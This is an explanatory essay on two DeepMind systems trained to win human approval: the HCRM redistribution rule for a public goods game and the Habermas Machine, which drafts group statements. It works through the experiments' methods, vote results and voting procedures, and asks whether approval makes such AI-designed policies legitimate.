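# AI-designed policies approved by human vote or group endorsement, and whether approval makes them legitimate

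## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems are designed solely to produce whatever a group of people will approve, as measured by votes, rankings or ratings of agreement. Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory, has built two such systems. One divides money and the other drafts statements of shared opinion, and people liked the results of both.

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, used machine learning to find a redistribution rule for an investment game. A redistribution rule sets each player's share of a common fund, based on what everyone started with and what everyone put in. They named their rule the Human Centred Redistribution Mechanism, or HCRM. People played under HCRM and under one of several rules devised by humans, then voted for the one they would rather play under again. Overall,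 HCRM won more votes than each of its rivals.

The other system, an AI mediator presented in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), reads the private opinions of a small group on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. It then drafts a group statement, a short text meant to express what the members can jointly accept. It is called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that agreement emerges when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. Participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators more often than not. They also gave its drafts higher endorsement, meaning they rated their own agreement with the text more highly.

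Suppose a city adopted a benefits formula designed by an AI and approved by vote, and a resident who had never voted on it asked why she should accept it. Officials could show her the vote share. Does approval give such a policy a claim on the people it would bind, or does it show only that the AI is good at winning approval?

### How a program learns what people approve

In reinforcement learning, a program takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its internal settings so that high-scoring actions become more likely. A busker could put together a set list in a similar way, by trying some songs, counting the coins in the hat after each, and playing more of the songs that earned the most. The coins would show him what pays on that corner, but he would need some other way to find out whether the music is any good.

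HCRM's action was to choose how to divide the fund, and its reward was votes. Training took millions of practice games, far too many to play with real people, so Koster and colleagues first trained neural networks (programs that learn patterns from examples) to imitate human players. They then used a simple formula to convert the simulated players' payouts into votes. HCRM therefore learned from predicted votes, which are votes that a model supplies where no person has cast one.

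A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict the next word. A phone keyboard does the same on a small scale when it suggests words. A large model can write whole paragraphs by predicting a word, adding it to the text and predicting again. Fine-tuning is further training on selected examples, which steers the model towards one kind of paragraph. Tessler and colleagues fine-tuned their model on group statements that earlier participants had rated as high-quality.

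Half the group may still reject a fluent statement, so the Habermas Machine needs a second component, a reward model, which learns from human judgements to predict how much a person will like an output. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes a forerunner of the Habermas Machine, with a reward model built from ratings. Each participant wrote down an opinion and then rated six draft statements for agreement on a seven-point scale. The researchers turned each set of six ratings into up to fifteen pairs, dropping ties. The model learned to predict which statement in each pair the participant would prefer, given the question and the participant's written opinion.

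The output of such a model is a score for each statement. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, which Tessler and colleagues used, the probability that a given person prefers statement A to statement B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two scores for that person. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The Habermas Machine generates a batch of candidate statements, predicts how each member of the group would rank them, and returns the winner of this simulated election.

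One system learned a rule by reinforcement, while the other picks the most promising draft from a batch. Both optimize for approval, which means training or searching for the output that scores highest on actual or predicted approval.

### The game and the vote

HCRM divides the proceeds of a public goods game. For example, four households might share a gravel drive. Each £10 load of gravel is worth £4 to each household, or £16 in all, so the group gains from every load. But the household that buys a load gets only £4 of that benefit, and it can drive on its neighbours' gravel for nothing, so each household does better by waiting for the others to pay.

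In the game, four players each decide how many coins to put into a common fund and how many to keep. The experimenters multiply the fund by 1.6. If they then split it equally, each coin contributed returns 1.6 ÷ 4 = 0.4 coins to every player, including the contributor. If each player starts with ten coins and all four contribute everything, each ends up with 16. If one player keeps her ten coins while the other three contribute everything, the fund of 30 grows to 48 and pays 12 to each player, so she ends up with 22. A player gains by holding back whatever the others do, but if all four hold back, each finishes with only the original ten coins. This dilemma exists whenever the multiplier is greater than one but smaller than the number of players. Koster and colleagues found that, as expected, contributions under an equal split fell as the rounds went on.

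Under a different sharing rule, the experimenters pay each player 1.6 times her own contribution. Each player then earns the most by contributing everything, so the dilemma is gone. But a player who receives two coins a round cannot earn as much as one who receives ten. The rule affects both how much money there is to share and who gets it, so reasonable people playing the same game may want different rules.

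One way to settle such a disagreement is majority voting, in which the option chosen by more than half the voters wins. If five friends vote three to two for pizza over curry, they eat pizza, even if the three barely care and the two hate pizza, because each vote counts equally however strongly the voter feels. With three or more options, there may be no majority. One remedy is to have people rank the options and combine the rankings by a fixed procedure. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments ranked several statements this way.

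### Why designers turned to votes

People have to tell a learning system what counts as success, and votes are only one possible measure. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews a wider body of work in which machine learning designs auctions and tax policies. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) describes a later game about a shared resource, for which the researchers trained a system to maximize the players' total return. That goal is sensible, but the researchers chose it, and it ignores how the players divide the return.

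The 2022 study by Koster and colleagues was an attempt to avoid building researchers' own values into an AI system. People disagree about values, they argue, and economists and political scientists disagree about which arrangements are fair or efficient. If researchers write in the values they think correct, the system may favour the preferences of AI researchers, who may be biased and may not resemble the wider population. Koster and colleagues therefore gave the system a "democratic objective", which was to design a policy that people would vote for. In their view, this relieves researchers of the burden of choosing a goal for each domain. Oliver Hauser, an economist and co-author, said in the University of Exeter's *‘Democratic AI’ makes more favoured economic policy decisions* that the approach harnesses "the principle of democracy", but he also called it "only a prototype".

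Bakker and colleagues reached a similar view through work on language models. The usual method of fine-tuning on human preferences assumes that pleasing one "generic" user pleases everybody. They think this is reasonable for summarizing an article, where the facts in the article settle what a good summary contains, but not for a question like whether to raise taxes on the rich. They also distinguish their system from others by its source of legitimacy, meaning the rightfulness that a statement can claim. Other systems base their statements on outside sources that people generally accept as truthful and unbiased, while theirs relies on the agreement of the particular group.

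According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), the critic Palomo Hernández argues that the designer's choice of optimization target, training data and method of combining opinions each reflects some idea of what deliberation should accomplish.

Suppose a reward model predicts four people's agreement with two draft statements as 7, 7, 7 and 1 for the first, and 5 from everyone for the second. The first draft has the higher average (5.5 against 5), but the second is far better for the least satisfied member. Which draft the group is said to prefer depends on whether the designer maximizes the average or the minimum, and the group has not voted on that choice. Bakker and colleagues built their system to allow either option and mainly used the average. They found no reliable difference in people's ratings between the options, so the choice mattered less in their data than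 this example suggests it could.

I think the fair reading is that the democratic objective removes one decision and leaves several others in place.

Koster and colleagues decided who would vote, in which game, against which rival rules and how the votes would be counted, even though they did not have to decide between equal shares and shares in proportion to contribution. They acknowledge that a majority objective can favour the many at the expense of the few.

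### Target, test and authorization

Approval can serve three purposes. If a school caterer adjusts her menu each week according to what the pupils pick, their approval is a training target. If she then runs a ballot between the new menu and the old one, approval is a test of the finished product. If the school agrees that the pupils' vote will decide the menu for the coming year, approval authorizes a decision, and the menu applies even to children who voted against it or were off sick that day.

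Predicted approval was the target in training HCRM, and it is the target when the Habermas Machine chooses among its drafts. A high score at this stage shows that the search worked, but it is weak evidence about real people unless the predictions are accurate.

The test came when real people voted on the rule or rated the statements. This is much better evidence, because people were free to dislike what they got, and the choice affected how much money players of the investment game could earn. The results still only compare the rule or statements with the alternatives the experimenters supplied. The distinction between target and test can also become less clear over time. Koster and colleagues used data from their elections to update the simulated players, trained again, and then recruited new people for the next vote.

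Authorization played little part in either experiment. In the investment game, each rule's share of the votes set its chance of governing four final rounds, but those rounds affected only the four people who had voted. The group statements in the other experiment did not bind anyone.

The designers mostly respect this limit. Koster and colleagues deny that their results support "AI government" and would leave the implementation of policy to elected representatives. Tessler and colleagues want any real use of the Habermas Machine to be part of a larger deliberative process with carefully selected participants. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a 2026 essay on the system, describes the machine's outputs as proposals for participants to criticize, revise, and approve or reject.

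Tessler and colleagues, however, compare their system with citizens' assemblies, which rest on the principle that legitimate agreement can emerge from free and fair deliberation. If that principle also covers machine-drafted statements, endorsement might do more than test the drafting, though it would take an argument to show how much more.

Much of the dispute over AI-designed policies depends on distinguishing target, test and authorization. They are easy to confuse because the same tally of votes or ratings can be evidence for each. Bakker and colleagues foresaw that this confusion could do harm if someone presented a consensus statement as unanimous when a minority had rejected it, or used it to justify an otherwise unwarranted course of action.

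## The redistribution rule that won votes

In Koster and colleagues' version of the public goods game, one of the four players, chosen at random, was the "head" player and received ten coins at the start of every round. The other three, the "tail" players, each received two, four, six or eight coins, depending on the group. In some groups, all four players received ten. Contributions worked as in the basic game, with the same multiplier of 1.6.

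A "referee", the on-screen name for a redistribution rule, then divided the fund. Nobody told the players how any referee worked, so they had to learn from experience, and they could see what everyone had contributed and received. Every group began with ten practice rounds in which the players shared the fund equally. It then played ten rounds under referee A and ten under referee B before the vote. Koster and colleagues recruited the participants online in the UK and the US and paid them up to £8, depending partly on how many coins they collected.

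### Three rules to beat

HCRM's main rivals were three rules that Koster and colleagues took from political philosophy. Write $e_i$ for a player's endowment, $c_i$ for her contribution and $C$ for the sum of all four contributions. Her contribution as a fraction of her endowment is $\rho_i = c_i/e_i$, and $P$ is the sum of the four fractions. Her payout $y_i$ from the fund is then:

- strict egalitarian: $y_i = 1.6 \times C/4$
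- libertarian: $y_i = 1.6 \times c_i$
- liberal egalitarian: $y_i = 1.6 \times C \times \rho_i/P$

The strict egalitarian rule splits the coins equally, and the libertarian rule pays players according to how much they contribute. The liberal egalitarian rule pays them according to the fraction of their starting coins they contribute, regardless of the number, based on the idea that people should answer for their choices but not for what they started with.

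Suppose the endowments are 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins. The head player contributes five coins and each tail player contributes all four. The contributions total 17 coins, which grow to 27.2. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the fractions of their endowments that players contributed are 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, so the head player gets 0.5/3.5 of the fund and each tail player gets 1/3.5. The head player also has the five coins she kept.

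| Rule | Head: payout | Head: payout plus coins kept | Each tail: payout | Each tail: payout plus coins kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 11.8 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 13.0 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 8.9 | 7.8 | 7.8 |

The tail players do best under the liberal egalitarian rule, and they have three of the four votes. But the head player ends this round with 8.9 coins, when she could have had ten by contributing nothing or 8.8 by contributing all ten. If she works this out and stops contributing, the fund shrinks to 19.2 coins and each tail player's payout falls from 7.8 to 6.4, the same as under the libertarian rule.

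People behaved roughly as this arithmetic suggests. In an experiment with 756 players, Koster and colleagues found that tail players quickly learned to contribute under the liberal egalitarian rule. Under the same rule, the head player's contributions stayed flat when the others had two or four coins, and she contributed less when the others were poorer. Under the libertarian rule, contributions rose over the ten rounds.

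A rule that wants votes therefore has to please three poorer players without driving away the person with the most money to put in.

### Training on predicted votes

Koster and colleagues used 4,809 ten-round games from pilot studies to train virtual players. These are neural networks that take in what all four players had, contributed and received in the last round and predict how many coins one of them will contribute next. The networks have a memory, so events in round two can affect a contribution in round eight. The researchers checked the predictions against the choices of 384 people whose games they had kept out of the training data.

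The virtual players also had to vote. In the pilots, the best predictor of a person's vote was her relative payout, meaning her payout divided by her endowment. Koster and colleagues put this into the same S-shaped curve that the Bradley–Terry formula uses:

$$P(\text{vote for A}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1.4\,(R_A-R_B)}}$$

Here $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the sums of the player's relative payouts under the two rules. Suppose rule A pays a tail player with a four-coin endowment four more coins over the whole game than rule B does. Then $R_A - R_B$ is 4/4 = 1, and the formula predicts about an 80% chance that she votes for A. For a head player with a ten-coin endowment, the same four coins make a difference of only 4/10, and the chance is about 64%. An extra coin therefore raises predicted support more when it goes to a poor player than to a rich one, and in addition there are three poor players.

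The study's preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), contains some evidence for the formula. Relative payout was the only measure that predicted real votes in all four of HCRM's matchups with other rules in the main experiments. But the absolute number of coins, which the formula leaves out, also predicted votes in the matchups with the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules. The formula also has no term for other players' payouts, so fairness to others cannot affect a predicted vote.

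An election needs an opponent, and the researchers looked for a tough one. They built a family of rules with two dials, $v$ and $w$:

$$y_i = v\,y_i^{\text{rel}} + (1-v)\,y_i^{\text{abs}}$$

$$y_i^{\text{abs}} = 1.6\,[\,w\,c_i + (1-w)\,c_{-i}\,] \qquad y_i^{\text{rel}} = 1.6\,\frac{C}{P}\,[\,w\,\rho_i + (1-w)\,\rho_{-i}\,]$$

The terms $c_{-i}$ and $\rho_{-i}$ are the averages for the other three players. Raising $w$ makes a player's payout depend more on her own contribution and less on the others' contributions. Raising $v$ shifts the weight from the number of coins each player contributes to the fraction of her endowment that she contributes. Libertarian is $w=1, v=0$, liberal egalitarian is $w=1, v=1$, and $w=1/4$ gives the equal split whatever $v$ is. Koster and colleagues ran elections among rules from this family, with virtual players as voters. Liberal egalitarian narrowly beat libertarian,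 with 53.3% of the predicted votes, and became the fixed opponent in HCRM's training.

HCRM is a neural network. Each round it receives twelve numbers (the four endowments, contributions and fractions) and returns four shares that add up to one. It has no memory of earlier rounds, and the order in which players are listed doesn't matter. At each of 10,000 training steps, the computer simulated 512 games under the network's current rule and 512 under liberal egalitarian, paired them, and added up the predicted votes.

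The researchers improved the rule by a policy gradient method. This estimates, for each of the network's internal settings, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the expected number of votes, and then moves every setting a little in the better direction. If $J$ is the number of predicted votes in a pair of games, the estimate has two parts:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[J] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\nabla J \;+\; J\,\nabla \sum_{i}\sum_{t=2}^{10} \log p(c_i^t)\Big]$$

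The term $\nabla J$ covers the direct effect, in which larger shares for some players change their payouts and therefore their votes. The other term covers the effect through players' behaviour. For example, a small payout in round three may change what a player contributes in round four. Here, $p(c_i^t)$ is the probability that virtual player $i$ makes the contribution it made in round $t$. The sum starts at round two because players make their first contribution before the rule has paid anyone.

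Without that behavioural term, the obvious way to win would be to give the head player's money to the other three, because training would not account for what happens when she stops contributing.

### What HCRM pays for

The finished rule is close to liberal egalitarian. It pays players largely according to the fraction of their endowment they contribute, which favours those who started with less. The main difference is that players who contribute less than about half their endowment get almost nothing back.

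Suppose the endowments are again 10, 4, 4 and 4, and one tail player contributes a single coin while everyone else contributes everything. The fund grows to 30.4 coins. An equal split would pay her 7.6 coins, the liberal egalitarian rule about 2.3 and the libertarian rule 1.6. HCRM would pay her close to nothing because she gave only a quarter of her endowment, so she would finish the round with little more than the three coins she kept. The shares always add up to one, so whatever HCRM withholds from her goes to the other players.

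Koster and colleagues conclude that people facing this kind of dilemma prefer rules that punish free riders, who take from the fund without contributing much. They describe HCRM as a mixture of ideas from across the political spectrum. It combines concern for unequal starting points with harsh treatment of people who withhold contributions.

Because the network has no memory, the researchers could draw the rule as a map, with the head player's fraction on one axis, the tail players' average fraction on the other, and colours showing the head player's share. The players never saw the map, but in a questionnaire after the vote they judged HCRM more transparent and predictable than the equal split. Koster and colleagues call this result "perhaps" incongruous.

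### How people voted

In the elections with new human players, HCRM won 66.2% of the votes against the strict egalitarian policy, 60.8% against the libertarian policy and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian policy. The four people in each group had just played the same games and so were likely to vote alike, so the researchers used a statistical test that keeps each group's votes together. By that test, all three overall wins were very unlikely to be due to chance.

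In the preprint, Koster and colleagues break the votes down by endowment. The table gives HCRM's share of the vote in each case. The "rational-player rule" is a second AI-designed rival.

| Endowments | Against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian | Against rational-player rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 56.8% | 62.2% | 43.5% | 55.4% |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 70.3% | 66.7% | 51.8% | 51.4% |
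| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 62.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 66.7% |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 68.8% | 57.5% | 51.1% | 64.5% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 70.7% | 59.8% | 64.5% | 47.9% |
| All, as published | 66.2% | 60.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% |

HCRM's largest margin, over the strict egalitarian referee, is probably the least informative. Everyone had played ten practice rounds with an equal split. The strict egalitarian referee then gave them ten more, and the screen comparing earnings before and after the referee's action showed no change. Some players may have voted against a referee who seemed to do nothing. Koster and colleagues worried that the practice rounds might bias the result, so they ran extra sessions in which players also played a libertarian block before the vote. HCRM still won in every case they checked.

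HCRM's 64.5% of the vote against liberal egalitarian in the equal-endowment game is a second win over libertarian. When all four players have ten coins, giving half your coins and giving five coins are the same thing, so the liberal egalitarian formula reduces to the libertarian one. In the four games with unequal endowments, where the two rules differ, HCRM and liberal egalitarian almost tied overall. HCRM won 711 of 1,396 votes (50.9%) by the preprint's counts, though it did better in some of these games than in others.

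Koster and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They pool the two most unequal games, where HCRM won 47.4% of the votes, and report no reliable difference between the rules. Their published test was one-tailed, so it could detect a win for HCRM but not a loss. With endowments of 10, 2, 2 and 2, HCRM won 162 of 372 votes. The virtual players' votes did not predict this result. HCRM's share of them against liberal egalitarian stayed between 51.0% and 51.9% under every endowment, while its share of real votes ranged from 43.5% to 64.5%.

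The paper and the preprint give slightly different vote totals for HCRM against liberal egalitarian, though HCRM wins a majority in both. The paper reports 951 votes out of 1,744 (54.5%), while the preprint's counts for the five endowments add up to 951 out of 1,768 (53.8%). The larger denominator is probably right, because only 1,768 is consistent with the paper's total of 4,776 participants in its first three experiments.

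The University of Exeter's press release overstated the result when it called HCRM "more popular with the players than any human-designed system". HCRM clearly beat an equal split and payment by contribution, but over the unequal games it roughly tied with a formula that a person can write on one line.

### Rational players and human referees

Collecting thousands of pilot games is expensive. If people simply learn to earn as much as they can, a designer could skip the human data and train on simulated players who do the same. Koster and colleagues tested this by training a second rule with "rational" players in place of the imitators. Each rational player has a number $g$, called generosity, that sets her contribution, and she adjusts it after every round:

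$$c_i = \frac{e_i}{1+e^{-g_i}} \qquad g_i \leftarrow g_i + \alpha_i\,\frac{\partial}{\partial g_i}\,(y_i + e_i - c_i)$$

The expression in brackets is her return for the round, and $\alpha_i$ is her learning rate. She works out whether giving slightly more would have earned her more, assuming nobody else changed what they gave, and adjusts her contribution in the profitable direction. Her votes still followed the formula the researchers had derived from human data, so the two training runs differed only in how the simulated players contributed.

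When endowments were unequal, the resulting rule neglected the head player and paid mostly the three tail players. Real head players soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone, including the tail players whose votes the rule seemed likely to win. Of 736 people who played under both rules, 57.2% preferred HCRM. With equal endowments, the two rules performed almost identically, and HCRM received 47.9% of the votes.

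This is good evidence that the human data mattered. Paying the majority at the minority's expense failed here because the minority could withdraw its money. This check on the majority would be weaker in a society where an outvoted minority has nothing to withhold.

A person who watches the game and reacts may be harder to beat than a formula from philosophy. In a further experiment, Koster and colleagues trained 61 people who had played before to act as referees. The training took up to an hour and included a quiz and three full practice games. After each game, the trainees learned how many virtual players had voted for them. They then refereed groups of real players with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4, and earned £2 for every vote. HCRM won 62.4% of the votes against them.

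The human referees seem to have lost because they were more reluctant than HCRM to give the rich head player a very small payout, and because they did not sufficiently reward poorer tail players who contributed most of their few coins. Speed does not explain the result, since the researchers made HCRM wait before each decision, and its average delay of about 40 seconds was longer than the human referees' 33.

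Koster and colleagues consider the referees a strong comparison because people have a lifetime's experience of fair and unfair sharing. Unlike HCRM, the referees could also remember how each player had behaved in earlier rounds. But they were amateurs with three practice games, compared with HCRM's millions. An economist with a week to devise a rule and test it on the same virtual players would be a stronger comparison.

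The players did not know which referee was human, and Koster and colleagues note that some might have preferred a person if they had known. *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2022) provides some evidence against that worry. In its laboratory experiment on redistribution, over 60% of participants preferred an algorithm to a human decision maker.

### A lottery, not a majority decision

The main experiments did not work by having four people vote and adopting the majority's choice, even though Koster and colleagues call their votes "majoritarian" elections and write in their abstract that HCRM won the majority vote.

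A lottery chose the referee for each group's four final rounds, and the group's votes only set the odds. If three players voted for HCRM and one for the libertarian referee, HCRM had a 75% chance of being chosen and the libertarian referee had a 25% chance. The outcome was certain only when all four players agreed.

The researchers used a lottery because it is a good way to find out which referee each player wants. Under majority rule, the other three votes often settle the result, and a player who expects that has little reason to think hard about her choice. In the lottery, each vote added 25 percentage points to the chance of the referee it named, whatever the others did, so players had nothing to gain by voting against their real preference.

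But it is a poor model of a collective decision. In these experiments, no group's majority vote bound the minority, and players knew before they met either referee that a lottery would follow. Koster and colleagues write in the preprint that players in the separate experiment with human referees finished with the referee that "won the vote".

Training did not use majority rule either, since HCRM learned to maximize the total number of predicted votes. The published percentages are also totals, pooled over hundreds of groups. A rule can win a majority in most groups and still lose the total vote. If it wins three to one in six groups and loses four to zero in four others, it wins most of the groups but only 18 of the 40 votes, or 45%. A figure such as 54.5% therefore means that slightly more than half of the individual players preferred HCRM, but it doesn't show how many groups would have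 adopted it.

### What later studies found

The same team soon tried to remove some of the hand-made parts of the method. HCRM needed a strong opponent to train against and a voting formula that the researchers wrote themselves. *HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) uses neither. Its rule competes against copies of itself, and a small network learns to predict votes from the payouts, contributions and endowments of all four players. If players vote with concern for others, its predictions can reflect that concern.

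In each of seven cycles, new groups of four played two games and voted for the one they preferred. Both games used the same rule, so any difference between them came from how people happened to play, and the votes showed which kinds of game people liked. Balaguer and colleagues used these votes to update the simulated players, improved the rule by pitting it against itself in simulation, and then recruited the next groups. The seven cycles took 1,656 participants. They needed repeated cycles because people changed their behaviour as the rule changed, so simulated players trained on early games predicted later games less well.

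In the final test, new participants gave the rule 54.3% of their votes against liberal egalitarian. If people had no preference between the rules, a result this good would turn up by chance almost 6% of the time (p just under 0.06), which narrowly misses the usual 5% cut-off. According to Balaguer and colleagues, a majority vote decided the third and last stage of this game, so the winning side got the rule it voted for, unlike in the HCRM elections.

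The rule itself, which was similar to HCRM, may be the more interesting result. It gave low contributors the same near-zero payouts but was learned from about a quarter as many games. The punishment also grew harsher with training. In one case where the head player contributed nothing and the tail players gave two of their eight coins, the head player's share of the fund fell from about 17% after the fourth cycle to 6.1% after the seventh. Because a method without HCRM's voting formula or fixed opponent also produced HCRM's threshold, the threshold is less likely to be a by-product of either. Still, the game and most of the researchers were the same, and the sample came from the same kind of online platform.

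Koster and colleagues dropped votes in their 2025 study of a shared resource. Four players received units from a pool that started at its maximum of 200, and decided how many to keep and how many to return. The returned units grew by 40% and refilled the pool up to that maximum. If the pool ran out, the game ended. The AI system decided how many units to offer each player, with their total return as its reward.

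Players kept about 150% more under the AI system than under the best of the simple rules, which made offers in proportion to what each player had last returned. Under that rule, a player who once returned nothing never received another offer. The AI system also cut off players who returned nothing, but typically for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer to bring them back.

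The researchers then wrote a simple rule that imitates this behaviour by mixing equal and proportional offers. The weight on equal offers is $(R/200)^{22}$, where $R$ is the size of the pool. With a full pool of 200 units, everyone gets the same offer. The weight falls to about a third at 190 units and about a tenth at 180, and below 180 offers are almost purely proportional. In a contest with a retrained version of the AI system, the simple rule left players with slightly less money in total but divided it more equally.

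Participants in this study did not vote, but they rated the rule they had played under on a five-point scale. They found the simple rule fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play under it again, even though players earned more overall under the AI system. Players under the simple rule read an explanation of how it worked, while those under the AI system were told only, in deliberately vaguer terms, that the manager aimed to make all players as much money as possible. This may account for some of the difference in ratings, so the study does not establish that people like equality or simplicity more than money.

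That possibility also matters for HCRM, because its players voted without any explanation. Koster and colleagues raised this as an open question in 2022, noting that people sometimes choose differently when they read a description of an option than when they try it. A public vote on a benefits formula would rely on descriptions, since few voters could try two formulas for ten rounds each.

No independent team appears to have repeated the HCRM elections with human voters. The closest outside work is an experiment that did not test an AI-designed rule. In *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation* (Salahshour, Shabani and colleagues, 2026), 76 groups of five played a public goods game for 25 rounds. In most groups, players voted each round on whether to give the doubled fund to those who contributed at least the average, to those who contributed no more than the average, or to everyone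 equally. In groups where voting cost nothing, players contributed an average of 6.99 of their ten units, compared with 3.88 in groups that had to split the fund equally.

Most people in the free-voting groups usually voted to reward the higher contributors. This result, from a different laboratory, fits what Koster and colleagues found about free riders. It also shows that a group can keep contributions up by choosing from a few simple rules, without a learned rule. When Salahshour and colleagues charged one unit to vote, players abstained on 26.7% of their chances to vote. They abstained on 40.0% when the charge was three units, and on 2.4% when voting was free. Voting on HCRM was free and part of the game, so its vote shares include people who might not have voted in an election that took some effort.

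## The AI mediator whose statements groups endorsed

Bakker and colleagues had built most of the parts of DeepMind's other system, the Habermas Machine, by 2022. They fine-tuned Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts). The fine-tuned model read the opinions of three to five people and wrote sixteen candidate statements, and a reward model picked the one with the highest average predicted agreement. In tests with new participants, groups preferred these statements to those Chinchilla wrote without fine-tuning more than 70% of the time. Participants also rated the opinions of others in their group, and 65% of the time they preferred their favourite model statement to their favourite of those opinions, although the people who wrote the opinions were speaking only for themselves.

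Bakker and colleagues print one example, chosen at random from statements on divisive questions. The question was whether to lower the speed limit on roads. One participant said yes, because slower driving causes less pollution and fewer deaths. Another was happy with the higher limits but wanted some of the lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, reduced and better enforced. The third thought the limits were mainly fine. The model wrote that current limits are appropriate, that enforcement near schools should be stricter, and that people need more education about fuel efficiency and pollution. This reads like a bland compromise, but two of the three people had asked for at least some lower limits, which the statement leaves out, and nobody had asked for more education.

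### From private opinions to a revised statement

Tessler and colleagues kept the two models and added critiques, a second draft and a different way of counting votes. Their participants never talked to one another. Each dealt only with the mediator, an arrangement known as a caucus. One question took about 15 minutes:

1. Each member of a small group, usually five people, privately writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
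2. The fine-tuned language model reads the question and all the opinions, and writes sixteen candidate statements.
3. The reward model takes one member's opinion at a time and predicts how that member would rank the candidates.
4. A voting procedure, the Schulze method, combines the predicted rankings, and the top four statements go to the group.
5. The members rank the four statements, and their combined rankings pick a winner.
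6. Each member privately writes a critique of the winner.
7. The language model reads the opinions, the winner and the critiques, and writes a new batch. The predicted and real rankings then take place again.
8. The members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The members therefore vote on four statements and never see the other twelve.

The two models learned from different judgements. The language model learned from statements with high quality ratings, and in the 2022 system the cut-off was an average of 6 out of 7. Bakker and colleagues ignored agreement ratings at this step so that the language model would keep producing a range of positions for the reward model to choose from. The Habermas Machine's reward model learned from participants' rankings of several statements at once. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, 2,110 people from a UK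 crowd-sourcing platform supplied the training data. They were reasonably representative of the country, except that too few were over 65.

A language model wrote most of the questions too. Bakker and colleagues gave Chinchilla 152 handwritten examples, had it produce 3,500 questions, and kept 2,922 after removing any that seemed likely to attract extremist or discriminatory replies. Palomo Hernández notes in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that Tessler and colleagues also removed questions that might provoke offensive comments. Such filtering is sensible in an online study with strangers, but it limits the experiments to fairly ordinary policy disagreements, such as whether to tax sugary drinks, so the results may not carry over to the disputes that most need a mediator.

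Tessler and colleagues also removed parts of the system and found that the simulated election contributed most to the high endorsement. In the 2022 system, by contrast, fine-tuning the language model raised agreement more than picking the best of sixteen drafts did, with coefficients of 0.40 and 0.12 in the same statistical model. In both systems, training on human judgements could make up for a model's smaller size. The Habermas Machine's fairly small reward model outperformed a large, state-of-the-art language model with no special training for the task, and a 1.4-billion-parameter version of the 2022 system beat the 70-billion-parameter model working from prompts alone.

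### Counting the predicted votes

The 2022 system averaged predicted agreement scores. This assumes that one person's 6 means the same as another's, and it rewards anyone who exaggerates. Rankings avoid both problems, but they can go round in a circle. Suppose nine people rank statements A, B and C:

- Four people rank them A, B, C.
- Three people rank them C, A, B.
- Two people rank them B, C, A.

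A beats B by seven votes to two, B beats C by six to three, and C beats A by five to four. Every statement loses to another one, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a rule that looks for the statement that beats all the others finds nothing. (The example needs more than five people because, with five voters and three statements, a circle always leaves at least two wins tied for the narrowest.)

The Schulze method resolves the circle by counting indirect wins. A has a chain of wins leading to C, because A beats B and B beats C. A chain is only as strong as its weakest link, and two statements may have several chains between them, so the method uses the strongest:

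$$p(X,Y)=\max_{\text{chains from } X \text{ to } Y}\;\min_{\text{links in the chain}}\;(\text{votes for the winner of that link})$$

Statement X ranks above statement Y if $p(X,Y)$ is greater than $p(Y,X)$. The chain from A to C through B has links of 7 and 6 votes, so its strength is 6. C's direct win over A has a strength of only 5, so A ranks above C. A also ranks above B, because its direct win has a strength of 7, while the chain from B to A through C has a strength of 5. A therefore wins the election. Here the method has the same effect as ignoring the narrowest victory, C's win over A.

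Another reason Tessler and colleagues chose the Schulze method, according to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), was "independence of clones", which means that adding a near-copy of an option should not change which kind of option wins. Suppose six residents want a pedestrian crossing and four want speed bumps, and there are two almost identical drafts for the crossing. If everyone votes for one favourite, the crossing's supporters may split three and three, and speed bumps win with four votes. Under the Schulze method, each crossing draft beats speed bumps by six to four, so one of them wins.

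This protection is useful because language models tend to repeat themselves. The Habermas Machine blocked exact duplicates but had no mechanism to ensure that its sixteen candidates covered different positions. Although the method can stop near-copies from distorting the count, it can't add a position missing from the candidates.

### The contest with human mediators

Tessler and colleagues compared the AI mediator with human mediators in groups of six. They picked one member of each group at random to act as the mediator and write a group statement, as Data Phoenix's *DeepMind researchers trained an AI to see if it could mediate discussions* explains. Participants preferred the AI's statement in 56% of choices and the human's in 44%. The AI wrote its statement in seconds, whereas the human mediators took several minutes.

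A 56% preference is a clear but modest win. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, it corresponds to a lead of about 0.24 points, whereas a two-point lead would give 88%. The figure is a share of choices, so it doesn't mean that 56% of people favoured the machine overall, although *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* gives it as a share of participants.

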